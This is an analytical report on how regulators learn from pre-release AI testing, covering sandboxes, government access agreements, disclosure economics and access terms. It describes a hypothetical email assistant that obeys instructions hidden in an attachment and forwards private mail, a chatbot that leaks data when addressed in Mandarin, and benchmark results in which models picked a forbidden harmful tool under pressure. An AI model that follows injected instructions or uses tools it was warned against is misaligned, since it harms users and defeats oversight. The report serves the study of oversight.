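# What regulators learn about AI behaviour from supervised testing before release

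## The three arrangements and what counts as learning from them

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model or system before its developer releases it to the public or puts it into use. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out plans for a testing body, observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because the firm knows more about its system than the authority overseeing it.

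Governments have tried to narrow the gap in three ways. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Under an access agreement, which is usually voluntary, a developer lets a government body test a model. State safety institutes also run their own tests, on unreleased models if they can get them and otherwise on released ones.

### Who runs them, and for what

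The sandbox is the oldest of the three arrangements. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first one in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), firms applied for one of two six-month test periods a year. Each successful applicant worked with a dedicated case officer, and the FCA could grant it a licence limited to the test or waive particular rules. The firm then tried its product on real customers and wrote a final report before it left. One firm sent sterling to South Africa through a digital currency, and every transfer arrived as rand in under an hour. The FCA made many of the firms testing such transfers guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds, and 41 of those firms went on to test.

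The FCA set up the scheme to promote competition. Its four stated benefits were bringing new products to market faster, helping their makers raise money, getting more ideas tried, and building in safeguards for consumers. Only the last concerned harm, so whatever the FCA learned about how products fail was largely a by-product.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 70 jurisdictions with sandboxes by the early 2020s. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extended the idea from finance to AI. It requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox for systems not yet on the market. Firms join voluntarily. As The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains, a participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to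 third parties. The Act also formally provides for learning, which the FCA's founding aims did not. An exit report records what happened in the sandbox and what resulted, and the firm can later use it as evidence in an audit. National authorities must also report each year to the EU's AI Office on incidents and lessons. But when the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline for these sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027, only one of the 27 member states had one running.

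Access agreements mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. On 5 May 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its testing centre, CAISI, had signed agreements with the developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI may evaluate their models both before and after release. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or missing safeguards (measures, such as filters or refusal training, meant to stop misuse or harm) so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Officials from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The main purpose is national security, along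 with a clear view of how American AI compares with foreign competitors.

An agreement of this kind only grants access, and the institute still has to design and run the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated 16 models in its first year and described three methods. Automated question sets give a quick reading of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat probe the model in depth, as an adversary might. In uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure whether the help made a difference. AISI recently compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with that of closed models. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through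 most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison did not depend on early access because all of the models were already public, but most of what an institute might want to know about an unreleased model does.

### From the first institutes to 2026

AISI began in April 2023 as a UK government taskforce on the most advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, when the government announced the change at the close of the first global summit on AI safety (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan founded one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one model, centred on safety evaluations, and distinguishes it from similar bodies in Canada, France and Singapore that fit it less closely. By November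 2024 the international network of such bodies had ten members.

Britain and the United States have both since dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

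### Testers without powers

A regulator is a public body, such as the FCA, with legal power to make, apply or enforce rules. AISI is not a regulator. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government ruled out any role for it in setting regulation or in decisions about release, and said the institute would not declare any system "safe". Araujo and colleagues found that the American and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory power. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, since it both evaluates general-purpose models and regulates the market they enter.

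Because of this split, knowledge about a frontier model has to pass from the firm to the tester, and then to whoever makes the rules, before it can affect a rule. In a sandbox the regulator supervises the testing, which removes one of these steps, although the FCA still depended on firms to write up their own results.

Developers share their models with testers voluntarily. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model. A developer's willingness to share is not always enough. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked both American developers to keep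 new models from AISI until US agencies had examined them. Access resumed after 17 days.

The obligations between tester and rule-maker are even looser. The founding paper commits AISI to share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers and regulators, who are free to decide how to use them.

One argument for keeping testers and regulators apart is that a developer may well show more to a body that cannot fine it. Another is the need for a trusted intermediary, which the British government wanted partly because competition law and worries about intellectual property make it hard for firms to share information with one another. Araujo and colleagues report critics' concern that an institute so close to the industry will lose its impartiality. Both sides could be right, since close ties may give a tester more access but also make it slower to publish its findings.

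### Four kinds of finding

A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system does harm, breaks its limits or fails to do its job. Unlike a mishap, it is repeatable. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* gives an example from a Singapore pilot in which 16 specialist testing firms examined the AI applications of 17 companies. One chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. Anyone with access to the chatbot could check for the fault, and check again after a repair.

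Much of the testers' work measures **capability**, or what a model can do. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, is not a failure, and defenders want it as much as attackers do. Regulators care about capability results because they indicate how much damage would follow if something else went wrong.

A model's **propensity** is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a coding model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures propensity separately from capability. The researchers gave each model a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, either of which could in principle complete it, and explicitly warned the model against using the harmful one. The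 safe tool then kept returning errors while the researchers added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Both tools were equally easy to use, so a lack of skill could not explain a model's choice of the harmful one. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worst, scoring 79.0% for choosing the harmful tool under pressure. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers changed only the harmful tool's name, to one that sounded innocent, and kept the warnings.

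These were simulations with 2025 models, and a safe tool that never works is unusual, so misbehaviour in an office should not be expected at the 79% rate. The increase from renaming the tool is more informative, because the tool and its consequences stayed the same. Tests of tendencies remain less developed than tests of capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a field in which researchers have mostly measured capabilities and have yet to agree on a formal model of tendencies.

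Testers can also attack the **safeguards** to see how well they hold. What they learn depends on which version of the model they have. A version with the safeguards removed helps them measure capability, but they learn nothing from it about the protections customers will get.

Finally, regulators can learn about **behaviour in a particular use**. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example that the ability to classify cases has a different significance in criminal justice than in recommending films. The Mandarin leak is another example, because it came to light in a finished application with access to confidential data. Sandboxes are well placed to catch such faults. A safety institute with a few weeks to test a general-purpose model is much better placed to study capability and safeguards, and can only guess at most of the model's future uses.

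### From a failure to a rule

Regulatory learning is a lasting gain in knowledge that an authority can use in supervision or rulemaking. A failure mode produces such learning only if someone observes the failure, someone records it in enough detail for another person to reproduce it, the record reaches a body with the power to act, and that body uses it in a rule or a decision.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release an assistant that reads and answers email. After about forty messages in one session, the assistant starts to obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an attachment, and forwards private mail to the stranger. A safety institute has ten days to test the assistant.

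If the testers run only short sessions, nobody sees the fault. If one of them runs a long session and catches it, but saves neither the messages nor the settings, the summary then mentions only "some weakness against hidden instructions", which nobody can reproduce or check after a repair. If the record is complete, but the access agreement lets the institute show it only to the developer, the developer fixes its assistant, the data protection regulator never learns of the fault, and a rival launches a product with the same one. If the regulator does get the record, but a month after it has settled its guidance on email tools, it files the record and the guidance still calls for tests of ten messages, which are too short to reveal the fault.

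When a developer privately fixes a fault found in testing, its customers are safer, but the regulator may learn nothing. The number of flaws fixed is therefore a poor measure of what the regulator learns.

Outsiders sometimes see a tester's views reach the top of government. On 30 November 2026 AISI posted a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times, in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. This warning may move a prime minister, but it is too broad for an official to draft a testing requirement from, because that would take a specific failure mode. Parliament was still asking for basic information.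 In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, the chair of the science and technology committee asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to serious incidents, and how confident the government was in developers' own tests before release.

### What reaches the public

Evidence about this chain is scattered. Institutes publish some of their test results. Authorities report on their own sandboxes and tend to find them successful. Academics have studied the financial schemes with statistics and interviews, and computer scientists have run experiments on testing itself. Economists have modelled what a firm would choose to reveal. The remaining evidence comes from announcements, press reports that rely on unnamed officials, and the text of the eventual rules.

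Confidentiality limits what the public can learn from nearly all of this testing. The AI Security Institute has said that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. CAISI's evaluations included models the public has never seen. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI's successor, CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

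The published findings are a partial, non-random sample. Details of how a model helps with a pathogen are more dangerous to publish than details of its arithmetic errors, so they probably understate the worst of what testers have seen. The findings may also understate what regulators learn, because an official can hear of a failure in a closed briefing and quietly toughen a requirement without leaving a trace that outsiders could follow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but a reader cannot tell from that total what the flaws were or whether they led to any rule. Because publication is selective, a lack of published findings about a model is weak evidence that its testers found nothing wrong.

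## What economic theory predicts firms will reveal

Much like the public, a regulator that relies on a developer's own test results sees some of them and has to guess why others are missing. Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s, usually with a seller and a buyer in place of a developer and a regulator. Depending on a model's assumptions, the seller reveals everything, only the good news, or next to nothing.

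### Inference from silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that there are fewer than three apples, because a seller with three could have truthfully promised "at least three" and charged more. The same reasoning rules out two apples and then one, so the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Likewise, the buyer takes a promise of at least six apples to mean exactly six. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to state the full number. This holds even though Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, and so has the strongest possible reason to hide things.

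Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called a persuasion game, and mentioned a regulated firm and its regulator as possible players. In his version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but cannot misreport them. He never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would, so the buyer never underestimates it. But a rational buyer is right on average, so he could overestimate the product in some cases only if he underestimated it in others. His opinion must therefore match the facts every time.

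If this held for AI, a regulator could treat every missing test result as a failure, and developers would disclose everything even if no law required it. But it depends on strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that buyers can verify a seller's claims at no cost, which is plausible for a count of apples but much less plausible for a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. Where claims are too costly to check, Grossman showed that a warranty can take their place, because a seller who offers less than full cover against breakdown reveals doubts about the product. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm. But as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, social harms can be hard to trace to a particular model, and limited liability caps what a developer would pay.

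The most important assumption, which Milgrom makes, is that the buyer can verify even the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Milgrom suggested relaxing this by making the amount of data the salesman holds uncertain, and left this for others to pursue.

### When the authority cannot tell what the firm knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considers managers who may or may not have received news about their company, such as an earnings forecast. Investors cannot tell which managers have news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Investors value a silent company less because some silent managers are hiding bad news, but they do not assume the worst. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) also finds that disclosure is only partial under this uncertainty.

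In such models, the firm reveals results above a cut-off and withholds the rest. Suppose a safety score can be anything from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the firm has run the test. The firm then withholds any score below about 39, because that is the average score the regulator expects of a firm that reports nothing. If the chance of a test is 95%, the cut-off falls to about 18. In both cases the firm withholds the worst scores, which the regulator most needs to see.

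The arithmetic is simpler for a flaw that a model either has or lacks. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw, so the prior chance of a flaw is 20%. Developers test 60% of the flawed models and 60% of the sound ones, using a test that is always accurate. They report clean results and withhold the rest.

| | Tested and reported clean | Tested, flaw found, silent | Untested, silent | All silent |
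|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flawed models | 0 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 800 sound models | 480 | 0 | 320 | 320 |

The authority hears nothing about 520 models, of which 200 are flawed. The chance that one of these models is flawed is therefore 200/520, or about 38%, compared with 20% for all models. If developers test 95% of their models instead, only 40 sound models go untested. The silent group shrinks to 240, and the chance of a flaw in one of them rises to 200/240, or about 83%. The chance rises because a silent developer is now much less likely to have simply not run the test, even though flaws are no more common overall.

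Suppose that in the 60% case the authority tests the 520 silent models itself, using a test that never raises a false alarm but catches only half of all flaws. It finds 100 flawed models and passes the other 420, of which 100 are also flawed. A silent model that passes therefore has a 100/420, or about 24%, chance of a flaw, slightly higher than the 20% before any testing. An authority that ignored the developer's silence would start from 20% and wrongly arrive at 11% after the same test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) makes the related point that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

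The authority would find more flawed models if it had a list of the tests that developers ran, even without the results. Of the 520 models whose developers reported no results, the list would show that 120 had been tested, all of them flawed. The other 400 were untested, and each has the usual 20% chance of a flaw. The authority would therefore identify 120 flawed models, compared with the 100 that the government's own test caught. Real tests make mistakes, and a developer could run one informally and leave it off the list. Even so, knowing which tests a developer ran can be as useful as running another test.

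*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Under one option it describes, a developer could block publication of the evaluators' findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of their work. The public would then at least know that findings existed, which is often unclear at present. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. That count alone does not show which of the other nine skipped the tests and which ran them without reporting the results.

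### Whether the firm runs the test at all

A firm that has to list its tests, or publish their results, may decide to run fewer. When disclosure is voluntary, testing carries little risk because the firm can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. In the 60% example, the authority puts the chance of a flaw in an untested model at 38%. A test gives the developer an 80% chance of reducing that estimate to zero, and if the test finds a flaw, the developer stays silent and is no worse off than before. When disclosure is mandatory, a bad result raises the authority's estimate. Averaged over good and bad results, the estimate doesn't change, so the developer pays for the test without expecting to make the model look any safer. Its main remaining reason to test is to find flaws and fix them.

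Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers. In his model, voluntary disclosure makes sellers investigate too much, because they spend money on information that helps them win a sale but is of little use to society. Mandatory disclosure is then an improvement because it weakens the incentive to investigate. It is doubtful that this carries over to AI safety. The information in Shavell's model mostly concerns what the buyer is getting, whereas a dangerous AI model can also harm people who never bought it. A developer that does not bear those losses may well test too little already, and having to publish every result could lead it to test even less, unless testing is also mandatory.

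Shavell assumed that both sides start out equally informed. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2020) considered owners who know more about their asset even before they investigate it. They found that mandatory disclosure then no longer gives the best outcome, and that voluntary disclosure is more efficient under some conditions. Developers are in the same position as these owners because they watch a model throughout its training, before any formal safety test begins. A rule that covered only formal test results would miss much of what they know.

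### Vague answers

In all of these models, the firm can hide a result but cannot lie about it. Much of what a developer tells an authority, such as how likely a safeguard is to hold against future attackers, is harder to verify. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements.

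In a simple example, a risk could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The authority wants a rule exactly as strict as the risk warrants, and the firm wants one 10 points laxer. If the authority took exact figures at face value, a firm with a risk of 60 would report 50. The authority would expect this and correct for it, the firm would lower its figure further, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the firm can still credibly report whether the risk is below or above 70, and the authority then sets the rule at the middle of that range, either 35 or 85. A firm with a risk of exactly 70 would like a rule of 60, which is equally far from both. Firms below that point prefer the lax rule and firms above it prefer the strict one, so none of them gains by lying. However, the authority cannot distinguish a firm with a risk of 15 from one with a risk of 65, because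 both report that the risk is below 70.

If the firm wants a rule 25 or more points laxer than the authority does, the authority learns nothing. More generally, Crawford and Sobel showed that messages can carry more information when the two sides want similar things. A developer and a regulator both want to stop criminals from stealing the model, so the regulator can expect fairly precise answers about security. It should expect less precise answers about a fault that might delay a launch.

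Competition between firms can reduce what a regulator learns, even though each firm could expose what the others leave out. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who decides whether to approve a new technology, such as AI, and has only firms' recommendations to go on. New entrants earn nothing without approval, so they recommend it whatever the effect on society, and the regulator learns little from them. An established firm is more informative because it also has something to lose. But as the number of rivals grows, the established firm becomes less likely to win the new market and has less reason to recommend even a good innovation. If the regulator is mainly concerned with avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero as competition grows.

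Callander and Li exclude from their model technologies that a regulator can try out on a small scale, or about which firms can supply hard evidence. Pre-deployment testing is largely an attempt to make AI such a technology, so the better the tests are, the less the model applies to frontier AI.

### Who takes part, and how much the authority can absorb

Sandboxes and most access agreements are voluntary, so the authority sees only the firms that choose to take part. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that a sandbox directly helps only its participants, who get free guidance from the regulator. This guidance attracts firms that are unsure how the law applies to them, but offers little to a firm that already knows its product would fail an inspection.

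Suppose 20 of 100 firms have a serious flaw in their product. Half of the 80 sound firms apply to a sandbox, but only a quarter of the flawed ones do. The sandbox then contains 45 firms, 5 of them flawed, so an authority that generalised from it would estimate that 11% of all firms are flawed, when the true figure is 20%. Among the firms that stayed away, the rate is 15 in 55, or 27%. The bias could also run the other way if the firms most in need of advice tend to have the weakest products. Either way, selection distorts estimates of how common a flaw is, but the flaws the authority finds are still real. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2025) counts unrepresentative participants among the main limits on what regulators can learn. She also warns that sandbox conditions favour regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

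Grossman's logic implies that an authority could treat a firm's absence from supervised testing as bad news, just as the buyer does with an unlabelled box. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* recommends against this and says regulators should make clear that staying out is no cause for suspicion. That is fair to small firms that cannot spare the staff and to firms that need no advice. But regulators who follow the recommendation strictly give up whatever they could have inferred from which firms stayed out.

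Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson argued in 2004 that regulators should be strategic about getting information, because the firms they regulate hold much of what they need to know. Regulators can compel disclosure, do their own research, keep up informal contacts, and make use of differences between firms, since a fact that embarrasses one company may help another. Each method has drawbacks. For example, compulsion works best when the regulator already knows what to ask for, and informal contacts bring back the worry about capture.

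A firm can also give a regulator too much information. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which firms gain influence over a regulation by supplying so much technical material that officials and public-interest groups cannot keep up. She partly blamed American administrative law, which obliges agencies to deal with what they receive but gives submitters little reason to be brief. A regulator that asked for every log from every test of an AI model could face the same problem.

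In a variant of Milgrom's game, the salesman has many pieces of data but the buyer can take in only a few. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has run 200 tests and an official has time to read ten reports, the official gets the ten most favourable. Milgrom's buyer is not fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item he has seen. The official is also right to be sceptical, but still does not know what is in the other 190 reports. Officials can avoid part of the problem by choosing the ten themselves, but for that they again need a list of the tests.

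### Repeated dealings and the threat of regulation

Grossman and Milgrom modelled a single encounter, but a developer and a safety institute may deal with each other over every new model for years. A developer that hides a flaw risks its reputation with the testers, who may be less sympathetic next time. *Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2019) studies an informed party and a decision-maker who meet repeatedly and can make voluntary payments to each other. It shows that full candour can always be sustained but is not always best for the pair. If the decision-maker reacts strongly to information, both can do better when the informed party is vague about extreme cases, where the decision-maker is most tempted to break their informal agreement. In AI regulation the extreme cases are the dangerous ones, so a comfortable long-term relationship could produce plenty of detail about ordinary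 faults and very little about the worst.

Reputation with customers may also keep developers honest. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models journalists who monitor whether developers pay the extra cost of making their AI safe and report what they learn to users deciding whether to adopt it. This only works for failures that journalists can find out about, which excludes many that testers see in confidence before release.

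A regulator that can block a product has more leverage. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) modelled a firm that needs a regulator's approval to enter a market, where the regulator decides using experiments whose results both can see. In the model, when the two disagree about how good a product must be, the firm provides more information than it would without regulation. Most safety institutes cannot block a product. Their nearest substitute is the possibility that a legislature will intervene if voluntary sharing fails, which influences developers only if they believe it could happen.

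Harsher penalties can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) considers a seller who must pay damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, makes the seller disclose less often. This is probably because the damages go to the buyer, who will therefore pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. A fine paid to the state would not compensate the buyer, so the result may not extend to regulators. Fear of liability can also discourage disclosure more directly. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested protecting those who disclose a risk before they have a remedy for it, since they may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress it.

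The most developed recent model of an AI sandbox supports using one. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that nobody knows how harmful a new AI system is and that its developer is more optimistic than the public. Under these assumptions, taxing the developer for harm works badly. An optimistic developer underestimates how much it will owe under a tax on actual damage. To correct for that optimism with a tax set in advance, the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, which the developer has a reason to misstate. In the model, society does best when the regulator first limits the system to a small number of users and decides whether to allow a full release after seeing the results. The regulator can do this without knowing the developer's beliefs.

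In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, everyone sees the results of the trial. They say their central problem is how both sides can learn about a risk that neither yet understands, rather than how to extract what a developer already knows. Their result supports testing with shared results and a power to refuse release, but gives much less support to letting firms write up their own tests. *Efficiency vs. distributional concerns in regulatory sandboxes* (Crampes and Estache, 2025) also uses formal models, but to study who gains and who loses from the innovations under test. Neither paper models a developer that finds a flaw during a sandbox trial and decides whether to mention it.

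### Predictions that evidence could check

Four predictions follow from these models.

1. Developers' own reports will contain fewer serious failures than independent tests of the same models, and the gap will be widest where outsiders cannot tell which tests a developer ran. If developers report as many failures as outside testers find, Dye's account of silence fits them badly.

2. Developers will be precise about faults they want help with and vague about faults that could delay a release. One could compare how often their reports on each kind contain enough detail for somebody else to reproduce the fault.

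3. Firms that join voluntary schemes will have different faults from those that stay out. Regulators could compare their sandbox records with the complaints and incidents they later receive about other firms' products. If the two look much the same, selection is a smaller problem than the theory suggests.

4. Developers will share more when a binding rule or a power to block releases looks likely, and less when the threat recedes. If they go on sharing just as much after a government has ruled out legislation, their reputation with the testers probably matters more to them than the threat did.

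## What access terms let governments see, keep and pass on

A developer's control over what a government learns starts with the terms of testers' access. These terms determine what testers can examine, which records they can keep and who else can read those records. If a government negotiates only over what testers can examine, they may find a fault that they aren't allowed to describe to the regulator.

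### What a tester can look at

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, adopts a scale with three levels of access. With black-box access, the lowest level, a tester sends the model prompts and reads its answers, much as a customer would, and gets only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some information about how the model produced an answer, such as the raw text of its reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to other possible words. The tester may also be able to train the model further on new data. White-box access covers everything, including the training data, the developer's internal test findings and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

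In the earlier example of the email assistant that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions after about forty messages, a black-box tester who ran a long enough session would see the assistant fail. With grey-box access, the tester could also read its reasoning and see whether it had mistaken the stranger for its user. A white-box tester could also check whether the training data contained any sessions that long. When the developer announces a repair, a tester who knows the cause has a better chance of telling whether the repair removed it or only blocked the prompts used in the test. Hurel and colleagues cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that black-box testers can misidentify causes because they know too little about a model's design. Such testers can also try only a limited number of prompts, and their assumptions shape which ones they choose.

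A developer can give testers a version of a model that refuses nothing and still let them only query it. Readers therefore learn very little about whether testers had access to the models' internals when an official announcement mentions models with reduced safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues developed their framework through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. They considered only private evaluators. Much of the framework should also apply to government testers, although a government can offer secure facilities that a small private firm cannot.

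### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would do research with each company and receive its major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart on recommendations.

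CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST said the new versions reflected directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI action plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the older partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. NIST did not compare the new terms with the old ones in its summary, so the clearest change is in the stated purpose. NIST presented the agreements in 2024 as a way to advance AI safety research, but in 2026 it emphasised national security and international competition. It added that the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to infer current practice from a summary published in May.

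The provision for classified testing could affect what officials learn more than any other provision. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, testers need to know the right answers, and for the most dangerous questions those answers may be secret. In a classified setting, they can compare the model's answers with what the government knows. But their report may then contain secrets, so that only people with the right clearance can read it. NIST mentions one group of likely readers, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. A finding could reach these officials quickly but never reach a consumer protection agency that could also use it.

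NIST's summary does not cover who owns the results or whether a developer can stop CAISI from publishing them. In one case, OpenAI and Anthropic informed the public themselves through blog posts, which NIST (2025) pointed readers to, describing security improvements they had made after joint work with CAISI and AISI. It is reasonable to repair a security flaw before announcing it, since attackers would benefit from an earlier announcement. But this lets the developer decide how to describe the flaw, and the public does not hear about flaws that remain unrepaired. Developers' own accounts have become more important since CAISI's successor stopped publishing its research.

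CAISI has also looked for technical ways around the problem. In March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Ideally, an agency could put secret questions to a secret model without either side disclosing what it holds. This would make access easier to negotiate, but the two sides would still have to agree on who may read the results.

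### Britain's voluntary access

In July 2026, two months before the 17-day interruption in AISI's access, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan said AISI was already receiving recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A developer could decide that "core" excludes a cheaper variant or a model that only its own staff use.

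Governments can get much more access than customers do. For cyber tests in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the developers' filters for hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. AISI also reports that its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support their decisions about safety. This access is valuable because a tester cannot learn how a company develops its models just by querying them. But the close work also makes AISI something of an adviser to the companies it tests, and companies usually expect advisers to keep what they learn confidential.

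AISI says that one of its tasks is to inform policymakers in Britain and allied governments. In the public description of its work, it does not explain which findings it can share with them or whether a developer has to agree first.

### The European Union's written terms

The EU's terms are easier to examine because they are written into law. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a firm and a national authority first agree on a plan for the sandbox trial. The obvious candidates for a trial are firms that make high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Article 58 requires authorities to offer broad and equal access, with priority for small firms and start-ups.

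*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* identifies several reasons why firms might avoid sandboxes. The authority cannot relax the Act's rules during the trial, and completing the trial creates no presumption that the system complies. Firms may also worry about confidentiality, although Article 78 obliges authorities to safeguard trade secrets and source code. The Act also offers protection from fines, but member states must guide, supervise and enforce at the same time, so a firm that enters a sandbox may reveal its product's weaknesses to a body that could later inspect it.

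When a firm leaves supervised testing, the national authority writes an exit report. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, can read the report only if the firm agrees. Both the firm and the authority must agree before it can be published. A firm whose product did badly has little reason to agree, so models of voluntary disclosure predict that the Commission and the Board will see mostly favourable reports.

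Two other channels do not depend on the firm's consent. The national authority sends its annual report, including any suggestions for revising the Act, to the AI Office and the Board, and must publish at least a summary online. It can also suspend a trial if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, and must then inform the AI Office. EU bodies should therefore learn of the most serious failures, but a failure that the firm repairs during the trial may appear only as a line in an annual report, with too little detail for anyone to reproduce it.

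This system will take time to produce evidence. The postponement of the sandbox deadline to August 2027 is now law, as Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) note in *MARLA*. An authority's first annual report is due one year after its sandbox opens, so a country that waits until the deadline need not report before August 2028. Buscemi and colleagues also list other ways authorities get information from firms under the Act, such as serious-incident reports and monitoring of products already on sale. Firms have these duties whether or not they volunteer for a sandbox, but most of the information arrives after release.

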